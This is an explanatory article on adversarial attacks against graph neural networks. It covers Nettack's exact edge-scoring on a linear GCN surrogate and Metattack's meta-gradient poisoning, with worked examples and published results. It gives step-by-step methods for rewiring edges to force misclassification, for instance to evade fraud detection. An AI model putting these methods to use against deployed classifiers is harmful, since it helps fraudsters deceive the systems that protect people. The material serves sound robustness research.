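# Adversarial structure attacks on graph neural networks from Nettack onward

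## Graph neural networks and the ways to attack them

A graph is a set of items, called nodes, and a set of links between pairs of them, called edges. Social networks, payment records and libraries of papers that cite one another can all be represented as graphs. A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that labels nodes using each node's own description (its features) and the features of the nodes linked to it. Günnemann, in *Graph Neural Networks*, lists molecular property prediction, cancer classification and fraud detection among their uses. A structure attack is a deliberate, usually small change to a graph's edges that makes the model give wrong labels.

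Research on these attacks took shape at the Technical University of Munich with *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018). Its method, Nettack, changes the predicted class of one chosen node by altering a few edges or features. It was unclear beforehand whether this would work. A prediction based on many nodes might be harder to change than one based on a single item, but a change to one node might also spread to its neighbours and do more damage than it could in isolation.

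### A citation network as two matrices

The usual example is a citation network, where each node is a scientific paper, each edge is a citation, and the task is to predict every paper's topic. The adjacency matrix A has one row and one column per paper, with a 1 where one paper cites the other and a 0 everywhere else. The feature matrix X has one row per paper and one column per word of a fixed vocabulary, with a 1 where the word occurs in the paper and a 0 elsewhere.

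*Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced the model that most attacks target. It treats citations as undirected links, so the adjacency matrix A is symmetric. Its version of the Cora citation network has 2,708 papers, a vocabulary of 1,433 words, and seven topics. The 5,429 links fill fewer than 11,000 of the roughly 7.3 million entries in A, so an attacker has far more edges to add than to remove.

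When only some papers in a network have a known topic, node classification means predicting the topics of the rest. Kipf and Welling trained their model on 20 labelled papers per topic, 140 in all, but gave it the words and links of every paper in the network.

### The graph convolutional network

Their model, the graph convolutional network or GCN, computes

Z = softmax(Â ReLU(Â X W₁) W₂)

where each row of Z holds one paper's probabilities for the seven topics. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The product Â X replaces each paper's word list with a blend of its own words and its neighbours' words. W₁, a matrix of weights that training adjusts, turns each blend into a short list of numbers (16 of them in the original experiments), and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The second Â blends these lists across neighbours once more. W₂ then turns each result into one score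 per topic, and softmax rescales the scores into probabilities. Training tunes W₁ and W₂ until the labelled papers' known topics receive high probability. Without the two Âs, what remains is an ordinary neural network that handles each paper alone.

Â is the adjacency matrix after two adjustments. The first links every node to itself, so that a paper's own words are included in the calculation. The second scales each link down according to how many links its two ends have. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, write the result node by node. For a node i with dᵢ neighbours, the node's own features get the weight 1/(dᵢ+1) and those of a neighbour j get 1/√((dᵢ+1)(dⱼ+1)). If a paper has three links, its own words get a weight of 1/4. A neighbour with no other links gets 1/√(4×2), about 0.35, while a neighbour with 99 links gets 1/√(4×100), or 0.05. The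 weights need not sum to one, so this step is not strictly an average, though the literature often calls it one.

A false edge therefore adds another paper's words to the target's blend and, by raising the target's link count, shrinks the weight of everything already there. Suppose the target has a single link and the attacker connects it to another paper that also has one. The new paper enters with a weight of 1/3, and the weight of the target's own words drops from 1/2 to 1/3. If the target had 99 links to begin with, the same paper would enter at about 0.06. On this arithmetic alone, one would expect well-connected nodes to be harder to attack, and Zügner and colleagues found that they are slightly harder.

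Because Â appears twice, a prediction depends on nodes up to two steps away. If paper P cites Q, and Q cites R, the first blend mixes R's words into Q's list of numbers, and the second passes Q's list on to P, so R influences P without a direct link. Leaving out ReLU simplifies the formula to softmax(Â² X W), where W merges W₁ and W₂, and P's row of Â² is zero for every node more than two steps away. Wu and colleagues found that this simplified model classifies about as accurately as the full GCN on many tasks, which suggests that the blending accounts for most of the model's accuracy. The Munich group had already used the same simplification to make their attack computable.

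*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, warns that one well-chosen edge can shift a prediction far from where the change was made. In a two-layer GCN, the effect reaches at most two steps, but that can still include many nodes. If an edge links P to a widely cited paper Q, every paper that cites Q is within two steps of P.

### Why neighbours help: homophily

Blending a paper's words with its neighbours' words helps only if the neighbours are informative. In citation networks they are, because papers mostly cite papers on the same topic. This tendency of edges to join nodes of the same class is called homophily, and the opposite tendency is called heterophily. *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (Zhu, Heimann and colleagues, 2020) measures homophily as the fraction of edges whose two ends share a class. This fraction is 0.81 for Cora, 0.74 for CiteSeer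 and 0.80 for PubMed, the three citation networks used in much of this research.

One paper's word list is a thin and noisy sample of its topic's vocabulary. Adding the words of four or five other papers, most of them on the same topic, gives a fuller sample and makes papers on the same topic look more alike. Li, Han and Wu (2018), in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, describe the GCN's blending as a form of smoothing and measure its effect on accuracy. On Cora, with 20 labels per class, an ordinary one-layer network reached 53% accuracy and a one-layer GCN reached 71%. With two layers, the figures were 56% and 80%. Kipf and Welling's comparison gives 55.1% without links and 81.5% with them on Cora, and 46.5% against 70.3% on CiteSeer. The gap is narrower on PubMed, at 71.4% against 79.0%.

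Li and colleagues proved that repeating the smoothing indefinitely erases the differences between nodes within each connected part of the graph, and Kipf and Welling got their best results with two or three layers. The two-step limit on an attacker's reach is therefore a side effect of using few layers to keep the model accurate.

When homophily is low, links can reduce a GCN's accuracy. Zhu and colleagues built artificial versions of Cora in which they could set the share of same-class edges. At a share of 0.7, the GCN scored 84.5% and a network that ignored the links scored 71.7%. At 0.1, the GCN fell to 37.1% while the other network scored about 75%. Real graphs don't always follow this pattern. On Squirrel, where the share is only 0.22, the GCN still beat the network without links, 36.9% to 29.7%. The artificial result matters most for attacks because it shows that misleading edges can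 leave a GCN less accurate than having no edges at all. An attacker who rewires a neighbourhood may therefore be able to push a GCN's accuracy below that of a network that ignores the links.

### Why attacks on images do not carry over

By 2018 researchers already had well-tested ways of fooling image classifiers. The attacker computes the gradient of the model's error with respect to each pixel, which measures how the error responds to a tiny change in that pixel. The attacker then shifts all the pixels in the direction that increases the error, by amounts too small to see. Four things make it difficult to do the same to a graph. Jin, Li and colleagues (2020) name the first three in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, and Zügner and colleagues add the fourth.

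Edges are discrete, so a citation is either present or absent, while a pixel can become slightly brighter. A gradient describes only infinitesimal changes, so it can misjudge the effect of adding or removing an edge. When Zügner and colleagues compared the gradients for individual edges with the actual effects of flipping them, the two often disagreed, sometimes even about whether a flip would help the attacker. Trying every combination is impractical, because in a network of 2,810 papers a single target has 2,809 possible links, and there are more than 10¹⁵ ways to flip five of them. Nettack instead picks changes one at a time, and later attacks made gradients usable.

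Because nodes in a graph depend on one another, an attacker can change how a model classifies one node by manipulating its neighbours, without altering the node itself. By contrast, an attacker who wants a fixed image classifier to misread a photograph has to alter that photograph. Zügner and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who hijacks some accounts and uses them to change how a model classifies an account the fraudster doesn't control.

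An attacker also has to hide the change. People can't judge by eye whether two graphs with thousands of nodes differ, as they can with two photographs, so a "small" change has to be defined by counts or statistics. Researchers still disagree about which definition is right.

The last difference is in the data available during training. An image classifier is usually trained without its test images. In the citation setting, the papers that await a label are already in the graph, and the model uses their words and links while it learns. This is transductive learning. In inductive learning, the test nodes are new to the model. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed were all designed for the transductive case. If the attacker changes such a graph before training, the model learns from the corrupted version,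 and the attack has to work after that retraining. If the attacker changes it after training, the setting is a little artificial, since a model could in principle get perfect robustness by memorising the clean graph.

### The vocabulary of attacks

That difference in timing is the field's main dividing line. In an evasion attack the change comes after training, and the model's weights stay fixed. In a poisoning attack it comes before. Jin and colleagues put both into one formula. Write G for the clean graph, Ĝ for the altered one, and f for the model with weights θ. The attacker looks for the Ĝ that minimises

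L_attack(f_θ*(Ĝ)), where θ* = argmin_θ L_train(f_θ(G′))

L_attack is low when the predictions are wrong, and L_train is the ordinary training error. Setting G′ = G gives evasion, because the weights are trained on the clean graph. Setting G′ = Ĝ gives poisoning, which is harder because every candidate change also alters the weights, so evaluating one exactly would require retraining the model.

A structure attack adds or removes edges, and a feature attack changes entries of X, such as the words recorded for a paper. Some attackers do both, and some insert new nodes. Eight years after Nettack, *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) still divides the literature into feature and structure attacks, and into evasion and poisoning attacks.

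Attacks also differ in their aim. A targeted attack tries to change the prediction for one chosen node or, in some papers, a small set of nodes. A global attack, which Jin and colleagues call untargeted, tries to lower accuracy over all test nodes. Targeted attacks are either direct attacks, which alter the target's own edges or features, or influencer attacks, which alter only other nodes. For example, a spammer who buys followers for an account is mounting a direct attack on it, while a fraudster who works through hijacked accounts is mounting an influencer attack.

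The budget, written Δ, is the largest number of edges and feature entries the attacker may change, with each added or removed edge counting once. On a citation network, an attacker with a budget of five might add four false citations and one false word.

The classification margin measures an attack's success on a given node. It is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A negative margin means the model misclassifies the node. Suppose the GCN gives a paper on neural networks a probability of 0.7 for that topic and 0.2 for the runner-up, "theory". The margin is 0.5. If the attack changes these probabilities to 0.3 and 0.6, the margin falls to −0.3. The model misclassifies some nodes even on the clean graph, so attack studies often choose their targets among nodes that it classified correctly before the attack.

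What an attack proves depends heavily on how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has everything, including the model's trained weights, which is rarely realistic but measures the worst case. A gray-box attacker has the graph, the features and the training labels but not the model. A black-box attacker lacks the labels too, and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) chose the gray-box setting for their comparison of seven attacks, *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, as a compromise between realism and the ability to diagnose weaknesses.

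A gray-box attacker can use the labels to train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the real one, then find changes that fool it and apply them to the graph that the real model uses. This works only if changes that fool the surrogate also fool the real model. Nettack's surrogate is the GCN without ReLU described above, and its attacks also worked on the full GCN and on quite different models. Ngo and colleagues point out that a real attacker would tune the surrogate properly, so a fair test has to do so as well.

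### The standard graphs

Zügner and colleagues ran their experiments on two citation networks, Cora-ML and CiteSeer, and on PolBlogs, a network of links between political blogs from the 2004 US election. They kept only the largest connected component of each network, which is the biggest group of nodes in which a path of edges joins every pair.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Average links per node |
|---|---|---|---|
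| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 7,981 | 5.7 |
| CiteSeer | 2,110 | 3,757 | 3.6 |
| PolBlogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | 27.4 |

Results are harder to compare across papers because the same dataset name can refer to different graphs. Cora-ML is a different graph from the Cora that Kipf and Welling used, but many papers, including the Nettack paper, use "Cora" for both. Kipf and Welling's version of CiteSeer has 3,327 nodes, over 1,200 more than the version in the table, because they kept the disconnected pieces.

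The last column matters for interpreting attack budgets. Five changed edges can replace the whole neighbourhood of a typical CiteSeer paper, but on PolBlogs they affect less than a fifth of a typical blog's links. All three graphs are small. Ngo and colleagues note that most early attacks ran on graphs of fewer than 5,000 nodes. Zhang, Cui and Zhu (2018) point out in *Deep Learning on Graphs* that social and e-commerce networks can have millions or billions of nodes.

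## Nettack: changing the predicted class of one node

On these small graphs, an attacker using Nettack can make a GCN misclassify almost any chosen node, often with only a few changes. The method works because Zügner and colleagues replaced the GCN with a model simple enough that they could calculate the exact effect of adding or removing any single edge. The attacker can then score every permitted edge change and choose the best one.

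### Targets, attackers and the two-level objective

Zügner and colleagues distinguish direct attacks from influencer attacks by the set of nodes the attacker controls, called attacker nodes. The attacker may change only the features of these nodes and only edges with at least one end at an attacker node. This set contains only the target in a direct attack, and only other nodes in an influencer attack.

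Zügner and colleagues' poster for KDD 2018, the data-mining conference where the paper appeared, gives an everyday example of direct and influencer attacks. Someone who rewrites the content of their own website is making a direct attack, and someone who builds a link farm is making an influencer attack. Under the rule about edges, influencers can directly change the target only through their own edges to it. A neighbor that the attacker controls can remove its edge to the target, and a controlled node that isn't a neighbor can add one.

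Within the budget Δ, the attacker looks for the changed graph (A′, X′) that maximises

max over c ≠ c_old of [ ln Z\*(t, c) − ln Z\*(t, c_old) ]

where Z\* = f_θ\*(A′, X′) and θ\* = argmin_θ L_train(θ; A′, X′)

Here t is the target node and c_old is its class on the clean graph, which can be either the true label or the model's own prediction. Z\*(t, c) is the probability the model assigns to class c for node t. The first line is positive when another class has a higher probability than c_old. The second line makes the problem two-level, because the weights θ\* come from training on the changed graph.

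Zügner and colleagues chose this poisoning version because node classification is usually transductive, so whoever runs the model will probably train it on the tampered data. They note in their poster that retraining can restore the original prediction. An attack that works only against frozen weights might stop working the next time someone trains the model.

Solving this exactly is infeasible because every candidate graph would need its own training run. Nettack instead trains a simplified model once, on the clean graph, and searches for changes that fool that model.

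### The linear surrogate

The simplified model is the GCN without ReLU:

Z′ = softmax(Â² X W)

Softmax turns a node's class scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. That sum is the same for every class, so it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another. The attacker can ignore softmax and work with the raw scores in Â² X W. This gives the surrogate loss:

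L_s = max over c ≠ c_old of [Â² X W](t, c) − [Â² X W](t, c_old)

L_s is the target's classification margin with the sign reversed, measured in raw scores instead of probabilities. When it rises above zero, the surrogate misclassifies the target.

With W fixed, edges enter this formula only through Â² and features only through X, which makes changes to either easy to score.

### Scoring an edge

Changing edges does not affect the product X W, which has one row per node and one column per class. Each row holds the class scores a node would get from its own words alone. The target's final scores are a sum of these rows, weighted by the target's row of Â². The attacker therefore only needs to know how that row of Â² changes when it adds or removes an edge.

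Write s(u) for node u's number of links plus one, the extra one being its self-loop. For two different nodes u and v,

Â²(u, v) = [ a(u, v)/s(u) + a(u, v)/s(v) + Σ 1/s(k) ] / √(s(u) s(v))

where a(u, v) is 1 if the two nodes share an edge and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over their common neighbours k. The three terms correspond to the three ways of getting from u to v in two steps when self-loops count as steps: wait at u and then cross, cross and then wait at v, or go through a common neighbour. For a node's weight on itself the formula is [ 1/s(u) + Σ 1/s(k) ] / s(u), with the sum over all its neighbours.

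Flipping the edge between two nodes m and n (adding it if absent, removing it if present) changes only a(m, n), s(m) and s(n). In the sum over common neighbours, only the terms for m and n can change. Zügner and colleagues therefore update each entry by subtracting the few terms that have changed and adding their new versions. Each update takes constant time, however many neighbours the nodes have, and the result is exact for the surrogate.

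### A worked example

Suppose a graph has four nodes and two classes, with one edge between the target t and a, and another between x and y. Before any blending, the words of t and a each give a margin of 1 in favour of t's true class, while the words of x and y each give −3, strongly favouring the other class. With only two classes, the target's margin is the weighted sum of these four numbers.

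On the clean graph, every node has one link and a self-loop. The row of Â² for the target t gives weights of 1/2 to t and a and 0 to x and y, and the target's margin is 1. Adding the edge t–x gives t and x one more link each and changes the weights as follows.

| Node | Margin from its own words | Weight before | Weight after adding t–x | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 1 | 0.500 | 0.389 | 0.389 |
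| a | 1 | 0.500 | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| x | −3 | 0 | 0.222 | −0.667 |
| y | −3 | 0 | 0.136 | −0.408 |
| Target's margin | | 1 | | −0.35 |

One edge changes the target's predicted class. More than a third of the damage comes from node y, which has no edge to the target but affects it through x.

Deleting the edge t–a leaves the target's margin at 1, because its classification then depends only on its own words, which have the same margin as a's. Zügner and colleagues note that Dai and colleagues, who published another attack on graph models in 2018, considered only edge deletions for node classification. An attacker limited to deletions has no useful first move on this graph.

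After adding t–x, a direct attacker with one more change could add t–y, which takes the margin to −0.97, or delete t–a, which takes it to −1.10. Deleting t–a was worthless at the start, but it is now the best move because a is the only neighbour still supporting the true class. Nettack rescores every candidate after each change, whereas an attacker who scored all the edges once and took the top two would miss this deletion.

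The same graph shows why influencer attacks are harder. If the attacker controls only a, adding a–x lowers the target's margin to 0.35, and adding a–y as well lowers it to 0.03, which is still a correct prediction. The only other edge the attacker can change is t–a, and removing it returns the margin to 1. No combination of changes to a's edges flips the target's predicted class, while a direct attacker can flip it by changing one edge.

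### Features, the greedy search and the running time

Features are simpler because the surrogate is linear in X. Switching on word i at node u changes the gap between a rival class c and the old class by

Â²(t, u) × [ W(i, c) − W(i, c_old) ]

The first factor is how much the target's prediction depends on node u, and the second is how strongly the word favours the rival class c, which Nettack takes to be the one that currently scores highest. Removing a word reverses the sign of the change. In the example, a new word counts at half its strength whether the attacker adds it to t or to a. Once the edge t–x exists, a word added to x counts at 0.22 of its strength. The expression is also the gradient with respect to that entry of X, and it gives the exact change here because the function is linear in X.

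The whole algorithm runs as follows:

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph to obtain W.
2. List the edges and feature entries that the attacker may change.
3. Find the edge and the feature entry whose change would raise the surrogate loss most.
4. Make whichever of these two changes gives the higher loss.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Step 2 also discards any change that fails either of two checks, which Zügner and colleagues added to keep the tampering unnoticeable.

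This search is greedy, meaning that it makes the best single change at each step. It can miss a pair of changes that only work together, so it isn't guaranteed to find the best set. But it takes much less computation than an exhaustive search. Five steps against one target in Cora-ML require about 14,000 edge scores, while an exhaustive search would require 10¹⁵ or more.

Nettack's running time is O(Δ · |𝒜| · (N · h + D)), where Δ is the number of changes allowed, |𝒜| the number of attacker nodes, N the number of nodes, h the number of nodes within two steps of the target and D the number of features. Each attacker node has up to N possible edges at each step, and scoring one of them means updating up to h weights. In the paper's timings, running time grew linearly with the number of changes and the number of attacker nodes.

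### Why gradients mislead on entries that are 0 or 1

Gradients can mispredict the effect of flipping an entry of A, because the loss curves between 0 (no edge) and 1 (an edge). The obvious alternative would still rely on them: it would treat each entry as a continuous number, compute all the gradients at once and flip the entries with the most promising ones. As Zügner and colleagues illustrate in their conference slides, this means predicting the loss at 1 by extending the slope at 0 in a straight line.

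In the worked example, suppose the edge t–x has a weight w that can vary from 0 to 1. At w = 0, the target's margin falls at a rate of 2.875 per unit of w. Extending that rate to w = 1 gives a margin of about −1.88, but the true margin is −0.35. The margin falls more slowly as w grows because a larger w also raises the link counts of t and x, which scale down the edge's contribution.

That error can change the attacker's ranking of edges because it inflates some more than others. The amount of bending depends on the link counts at both ends. The slope can also have the wrong sign. If the words of x and y had a margin of 0.8 instead of −3, the slope at zero would be −0.025, and a gradient attacker would conclude that the edge slightly harms the target. Yet adding the edge in full raises the margin to about 1.016. The numbers are tiny in this case, but the sign errors that Zügner and colleagues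 found can arise in this way.

*Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019) also attributes the weakness of image-style attacks on graphs to inaccurate gradients, and proposes using integrated gradients instead. The attacker adds up the slopes at many points between an edge's two values, rather than using only the slope at one end. If only one edge changes along that path, the total approaches the true change, but this requires many gradient computations. Nettack computes the true change on its surrogate directly, using the formula for Â².

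### Results on the GCN

For each dataset, Zügner and colleagues made five random splits, with labels for 20% of the nodes. They trained the surrogate on half of the labelled nodes and used the other half to decide when to stop training. From the test nodes that the surrogate classified correctly, they took 40 targets per split: the ten with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest, and twenty at random.

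"Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data" set the budget for each target node at its number of links plus two. After each attack, the paper trained the model under attack on the changed graph ten times and counted how often the model classified the target correctly. For influencer attacks, it picked five attacker nodes at random from the target's neighbourhood.

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* compares Nettack with two simpler direct attacks that change only edges. The gradient attack adapts the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack on image classifiers, so that the adjacency matrix still contains only zeros and ones. The random attack connects the target to randomly chosen nodes of other classes. The table gives the share of targets that a retrained GCN still classified correctly.

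| Attack | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Gradient | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Random | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Nettack, influencer | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The first row is below 1 because the surrogate's predictions, not the GCN's, determined which nodes counted as correctly classified. A quarter of the targets were also deliberately chosen as borderline cases.

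The direct attack succeeds on nearly every target, but its budget was large. It could make as many changes as the target has links, plus two, which is enough to delete all of the target's links and add two false ones. The large budget also helped the random attack. On PolBlogs, where a typical blog has 27 links, the random attack could add 29 links to blogs of the opposite camp, and it did slightly more damage than the gradient attack.

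Nettack often needed far fewer changes than its budget allowed. When it could alter both edges and features, about three changes were enough on average to make the surrogate model misclassify the target. Changing only edges affected the surrogate loss more than changing only features. Günnemann later plotted edge-only evasion attacks on Cora-ML, with budgets equal to the target's number of links and half that number, and concluded that Nettack could change the prediction for almost any node.

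The comparison with the gradient attack only partly supports the argument about misleading gradients. On Cora-ML the two attacks are nearly level, at 0.01 and 0.03, and Nettack had the advantage of changing words as well as edges. The comparison is fairer on PolBlogs, which has no node features, and the gap there is large. But the bending in the worked example comes from link counts that rise from one to two. One more link hardly matters to a blog that already has dozens, so the target's own link count can't explain why the gradient attack did so badly on PolBlogs, the densest graph, and the published figures don't show what does.

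Influencer attacks are much weaker. They lower the GCN's accuracy by 23 points on Cora-ML and 26 on CiteSeer, but only 7 on PolBlogs. One plausible reason for the difference is that five neighbours make up most of a typical paper's neighbourhood but only a small part of a typical blog's.

It is also not certain which graph the Cora-ML column describes. The authors' slides report the same GCN results but list 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges, while the paper lists 2,810 and 7,981.

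### Transfer to other models

The surrogate is a simplified GCN, so an attack that works on it might be expected to work on a GCN. Zügner and colleagues also tested the changed graphs on two models with different designs, the Column Network and DeepWalk. The Column Network is also a neural network that combines a node's features with information from its neighbours. DeepWalk learns a vector for each node from random walks along the edges, without using features or class labels, and logistic regression then predicts the class from that vector. Because DeepWalk uses no features, the attacks on it changed only edges.

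| Attack | Cora-ML: Column Network | Cora-ML: DeepWalk | CiteSeer: Column Network | CiteSeer: DeepWalk | PolBlogs: Column Network | PolBlogs: DeepWalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Gradient | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Random | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
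| Nettack, influencer | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.91 |

The first row follows the KDD poster. The preprint swaps the Column Network and DeepWalk figures in that row, almost certainly by mistake. The slides match the poster, giving 83.8% for DeepWalk on the clean Cora-ML graph, and so does the column order in a short summary that Zügner and colleagues published in 2019. The swap matters most on PolBlogs, where the preprint's figures would mean that the influencer attack raised DeepWalk's accuracy from 0.63 to 0.91. The corrected figures show a drop from 0.92 to 0.91, so the attack had practically no effect.

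A second discrepancy is harder to resolve. The 2019 summary gives the Column Network's clean accuracy on PolBlogs as 0.82 instead of the earlier 0.63, but its figures under attack are nearly unchanged. The influencer attack therefore lowered that model's accuracy by either 1 or 20 percentage points, depending on which clean figure is right.

The effect on DeepWalk is more surprising, because it shares no layers, weights or training objective with the surrogate, yet direct attacks lower its accuracy about as far as the GCN's. Both models rely on a node's surroundings, which Nettack's edge changes corrupt. The Column Network is more robust on all three graphs. Homophily probably matters too, since Nettack ranked first of seven attacks on homophilous graphs and near last on heterophilous ones in the 2026 comparison by Ngo and colleagues. A longer journal version, *Adversarial Attacks on Graph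 Neural Networks* (2020), adds an analysis of patterns in the attacks, as a first step towards detecting them.

### Well-connected targets

Zügner and colleagues also broke down the results by the target's number of links.

| Links of the target | Correct on the clean graph | Correct after Nettack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.878 | 0.003 |
| 6 to 10 | 0.823 | 0.009 |
| 11 to 20 | 1.0 | 0.014 |
| 21 to 100 | 1.0 | 0.036 |
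| Over 100 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

Well-connected nodes look only slightly harder to attack, but the attacker's budget grew with the number of links. It was five changes for a node with three links and 102 for a node with 100. The table therefore shows how nodes fare when the attacker can add more neighbours than they already have, not how they fare against a fixed number of false edges.

The results are quite different with budgets of at most five changes. Ngo and colleagues included the ten best-connected correctly classified nodes among their targets, and the attacks they compared caused misclassification rates of only 5% to 28% on such nodes, even without a defence. They also criticise Nettack's method of choosing 40 targets, which many later papers copied. It picks nodes by margin or at random, so it may include few well-connected ones and make attacks look stronger than they are. The fixed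 budget seems the more realistic test for a social network, where an attacker might manage to add a few false links to a popular account but not a hundred.

### An attacker who knows a tenth of the graph

The experiments above gave the attacker the whole graph. Zügner and colleagues also ran Nettack with only the part of the Cora graph around the target. They collected the target's neighbours, then the neighbours' neighbours, and so on until they had a given share of all nodes. They trained the surrogate on that part alone, used Nettack to choose changes there, copied the changes to the full graph and trained a GCN on the result.

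Direct attacks still lowered the target's margin substantially when the attacker knew only 10% of the graph, although attacks with full knowledge succeeded with the fewest changes. This is probably because only nodes within two steps of the target affect its prediction in the surrogate, and the known part of the graph, which grows outwards from the target, is likely to contain most or all of them. The attacker mainly has less data to train the surrogate and fewer distant nodes to connect to the target. Influencer attacks needed about 75% of the graph, and many more changes, to succeed.

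### What success after retraining means

Nettack searches for changes to the graph using a surrogate model whose weights come from the clean graph and stay fixed, as the 2019 summary makes explicit. Zügner and colleagues retrain the real model only after the search, to measure the damage, so every accuracy figure they report for the GCN, the Column Network and DeepWalk under attack comes from a model trained on the changed graph. Because the search itself involves no retraining, it does not solve the two-level problem Nettack began with. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, describe Nettack's approach as a way of circumventing that problem.

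The difference affects which changes Nettack can find. A poisoning attacker can harm a prediction by altering the model's input around the target, or by altering what the model learns from the labelled nodes. Nettack looks only for the first kind of harm. In the worked example, deleting x–y doesn't change the target's score, because neither node is within two steps of t. If x were a labelled node, the deletion would alter the training data and could shift the weights used for every node in the graph, but Nettack would still score it as having no effect.

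Zügner and colleagues conclude from the results that the surrogate loss approximates the real loss closely enough for the attacks to survive retraining. This is likely because changing a handful of edges among several thousand barely changes the trained weights. The target is also unlabelled, so misclassifying it adds nothing to the error that training minimizes. An attack on one node's surroundings can therefore work almost as well after retraining as before. In the paper's comparison on Cora, direct attacks succeeded on nearly every target in both cases.

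The published figures are therefore a lower bound on what a poisoning attacker could achieve with the same budget. For direct attacks on a GCN, a stronger method could add little, since only 1% to 6% of targets are still classified correctly. For influencer attacks, 62% to 86% are, and Nettack's results don't show whether this is because the GCN is robust or because the search is limited. What the model learns matters even more to an attacker who wants to lower accuracy across the whole graph, so Zügner and Günnemann included the training steps in the search for that purpose.

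## Metattack: poisoning the graph before training

Metattack, which Zügner and Günnemann published in 2019, lowers a model's accuracy across all the test nodes. It changes edges before training, choosing them by estimating how each change would affect the trained model. After it changed 5% of the edges in Cora-ML, a GCN trained on the altered graph misclassified 24.5% of the unlabelled nodes, up from 16.6%.

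### The graph as a hyperparameter

The attacker looks for the changed graph Ĝ, within the budget Δ, that maximises

L_atk(f_θ\*(Ĝ)), where θ\* = argmin_θ L_train(f_θ(Ĝ))

This is the poisoning case of Jin and colleagues' formula, with the sign of L_atk reversed because L_atk here is the classification error, which the attacker wants to raise.

Changing 5% of Cora-ML's edges means choosing 399 flips from about 3.9 million pairs of nodes. Nettack avoided retraining for every candidate by freezing the weights. Zügner and Günnemann instead borrowed a technique for tuning hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that training doesn't adjust. The technique involves training a model, measuring its final loss and differentiating that loss with respect to the hyperparameter through every training step. Metattack treats the adjacency matrix as the hyperparameter and adjusts it to make the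 trained model worse.

Muñoz-González and colleagues had used the same idea in 2017 to poison simple linear classifiers trained on independent data points, but they had little success against deep networks.

### Differentiating through training

Suppose training starts from weights θ₀ and takes T steps of gradient descent with learning rate α:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α ∂L_train/∂θₜ

The graph affects the attacker's loss both directly, through the model's predictions, and indirectly, through the final weights θ_T. By the chain rule,

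dL_atk/dA = ∂L_atk/∂A + (∂L_atk/∂θ_T) · (dθ_T/dA)

This total is the meta-gradient. Only dθ_T/dA is hard to obtain, and it comes from differentiating the training step itself:

dθₜ₊₁/dA = dθₜ/dA − α [ ∂²L_train/∂A∂θₜ + (∂²L_train/∂θₜ²) · (dθₜ/dA) ]

The first term in the brackets is the edge's effect on the current training step. The second is its effect through earlier steps, which shifted the weights at which the current gradient is computed. The recurrence starts at dθ₀/dA = 0 because the random initial weights don't depend on the graph. Writing it out for all T steps is called unrolling the training. In practice, software works backwards from the final loss to the first step, which gives the derivative for every pair of nodes in one pass.

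### An example with one edge and one weight

In a toy example, a model has a single weight θ and a single labelled node, which receives its input through an edge of weight a. The model's output for that node is aθ, the correct output is 1, and the training loss is ½(aθ − 1)². A test node whose correct output is also 1 receives its input without that edge, so the model's output for it is θ and the attacker's loss is ½(θ − 1)².

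Training starts at θ = 0 and takes one step of size 0.5. The gradient of the training loss with respect to θ is a(aθ − 1), which equals −a at the start, so the step gives θ = 0.5a.

With the edge in place, a = 1, θ = 0.5 and the attacker's loss is 0.125. The meta-gradient is (θ − 1) · dθ/da = −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25. It is negative, so weakening the edge raises the loss. Deleting the edge leaves θ at 0 and raises the loss to 0.5. If the attacker held θ fixed, the gradient would be zero, because a doesn't appear in ½(θ − 1)². The attacker would then have no reason to change this edge, even though the model can't learn without it.

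The example also shows how rough the estimate can be. A slope of −0.25 predicts that deletion will raise the loss by 0.25, but the true rise is 0.375. If training takes a second step, θ reaches 0.75 and the meta-gradient shrinks to −0.0625, while deletion raises the loss by 0.47. The meta-gradient accounts for training, but it is still a gradient, so Metattack is subject to the kind of error that Nettack's exact edge scores avoid.

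### Choosing the edges

For each pair of nodes, Metattack computes the score

S(u, v) = meta-gradient(u, v) × (1 − 2a(u, v))

where a(u, v) is the pair's entry in the adjacency matrix. The second factor is therefore 1 for a possible insertion and −1 for a possible deletion. A positive score means that flipping the edge should raise the attacker's loss. In the example, the score for deleting the edge is −0.25 × −1 = 0.25.

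The attack then runs as follows:

1. Train a surrogate on the clean graph and use it to predict the missing labels.
2. Start again from random weights and train the surrogate on the current graph.
3. Compute the meta-gradient through that training run and score every pair of nodes.
4. Flip the permitted pair with the highest score.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

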